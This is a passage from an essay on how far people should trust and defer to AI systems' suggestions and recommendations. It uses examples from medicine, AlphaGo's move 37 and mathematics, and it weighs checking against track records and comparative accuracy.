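Withholding some possibilities doesn't make what a system reveals any less reliable. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture would be just as good if Claude had withheld a better one. A recommendation is more vulnerable to omissions, because "choose the first proposal" may be bad advice if the system left out an alternative or a risk.

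### When to accept what an AI system offers

If a system names a possibility, you should usually consider checking it, which doesn't require thinking it likely. How far to go depends on the expense, effort and risk of checking, and on what is at stake. Rerunning a random-number generator is easy, but taking a tissue sample can do harm, so the patient should not ask for a dozen tests just because a chatbot has listed a dozen diseases. She could ask the chatbot which findings would count for or against each disease, and take the answers to her specialist, who can judge whether any of the diseases is worth testing for.

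A recommendation without an explanation needs more support than one with an explanation. You have good reason to accept it if the same version of the system has a good record on similar questions, including cases where the right answer surprised people. Such a record is in one respect easier to get for an AI system than for a doctor. A hospital could give the system thousands of old cases that ended in an unexpected diagnosis, remove the diagnosis, and count how often the system suggests it. This would work only if the system hadn't seen those cases in training, and the hospital would have to repeat the test for each new version.

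Sometimes people shouldn't defer to an AI system at all. If a chatbot tells a patient that she has a disease nobody else has described, and can't suggest any finding that would confirm it, she has no reason to act on it. If a model tells a laboratory to drop a safety project but gives no reasons, the laboratory shouldn't drop it on that advice alone. It could ask the model what might go wrong with the project and have its own researchers examine the answers.

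A serious argument for deferring more widely than this is that people who accept only what they can check or understand will reject some of the best advice, especially where a system's awareness most exceeds theirs. Schut and colleagues recall move 37, which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol, and which surprised both Lee and the commentators. A team that played only the moves it understood might well have rejected it. Human checks also fail, as they did when years of review missed the attack on HAWK, and in an emergency there may be no time for them.

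How far people should defer also depends on whether the system does better than the alternative, rather than on its absolute reliability. If the system is right 70% of the time and the best available person is right 60% of the time, people should follow the system, even though it is often wrong. This argument is strong in fields where people can measure how often each is right, and it may justify deferring to AI systems far more than most people now do.

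It is weaker in fields where nobody can check who was right, because then nobody knows the two percentages. A system's success in mathematics, chess and medicine is some evidence for deferring to it more widely, but *TASTE* is a reason for caution, since models that excel at mathematics did poorly there. The experts' labels may be wrong, and the best way to find out is to have the models name what the experts have missed and see over the following years how often the models were right.
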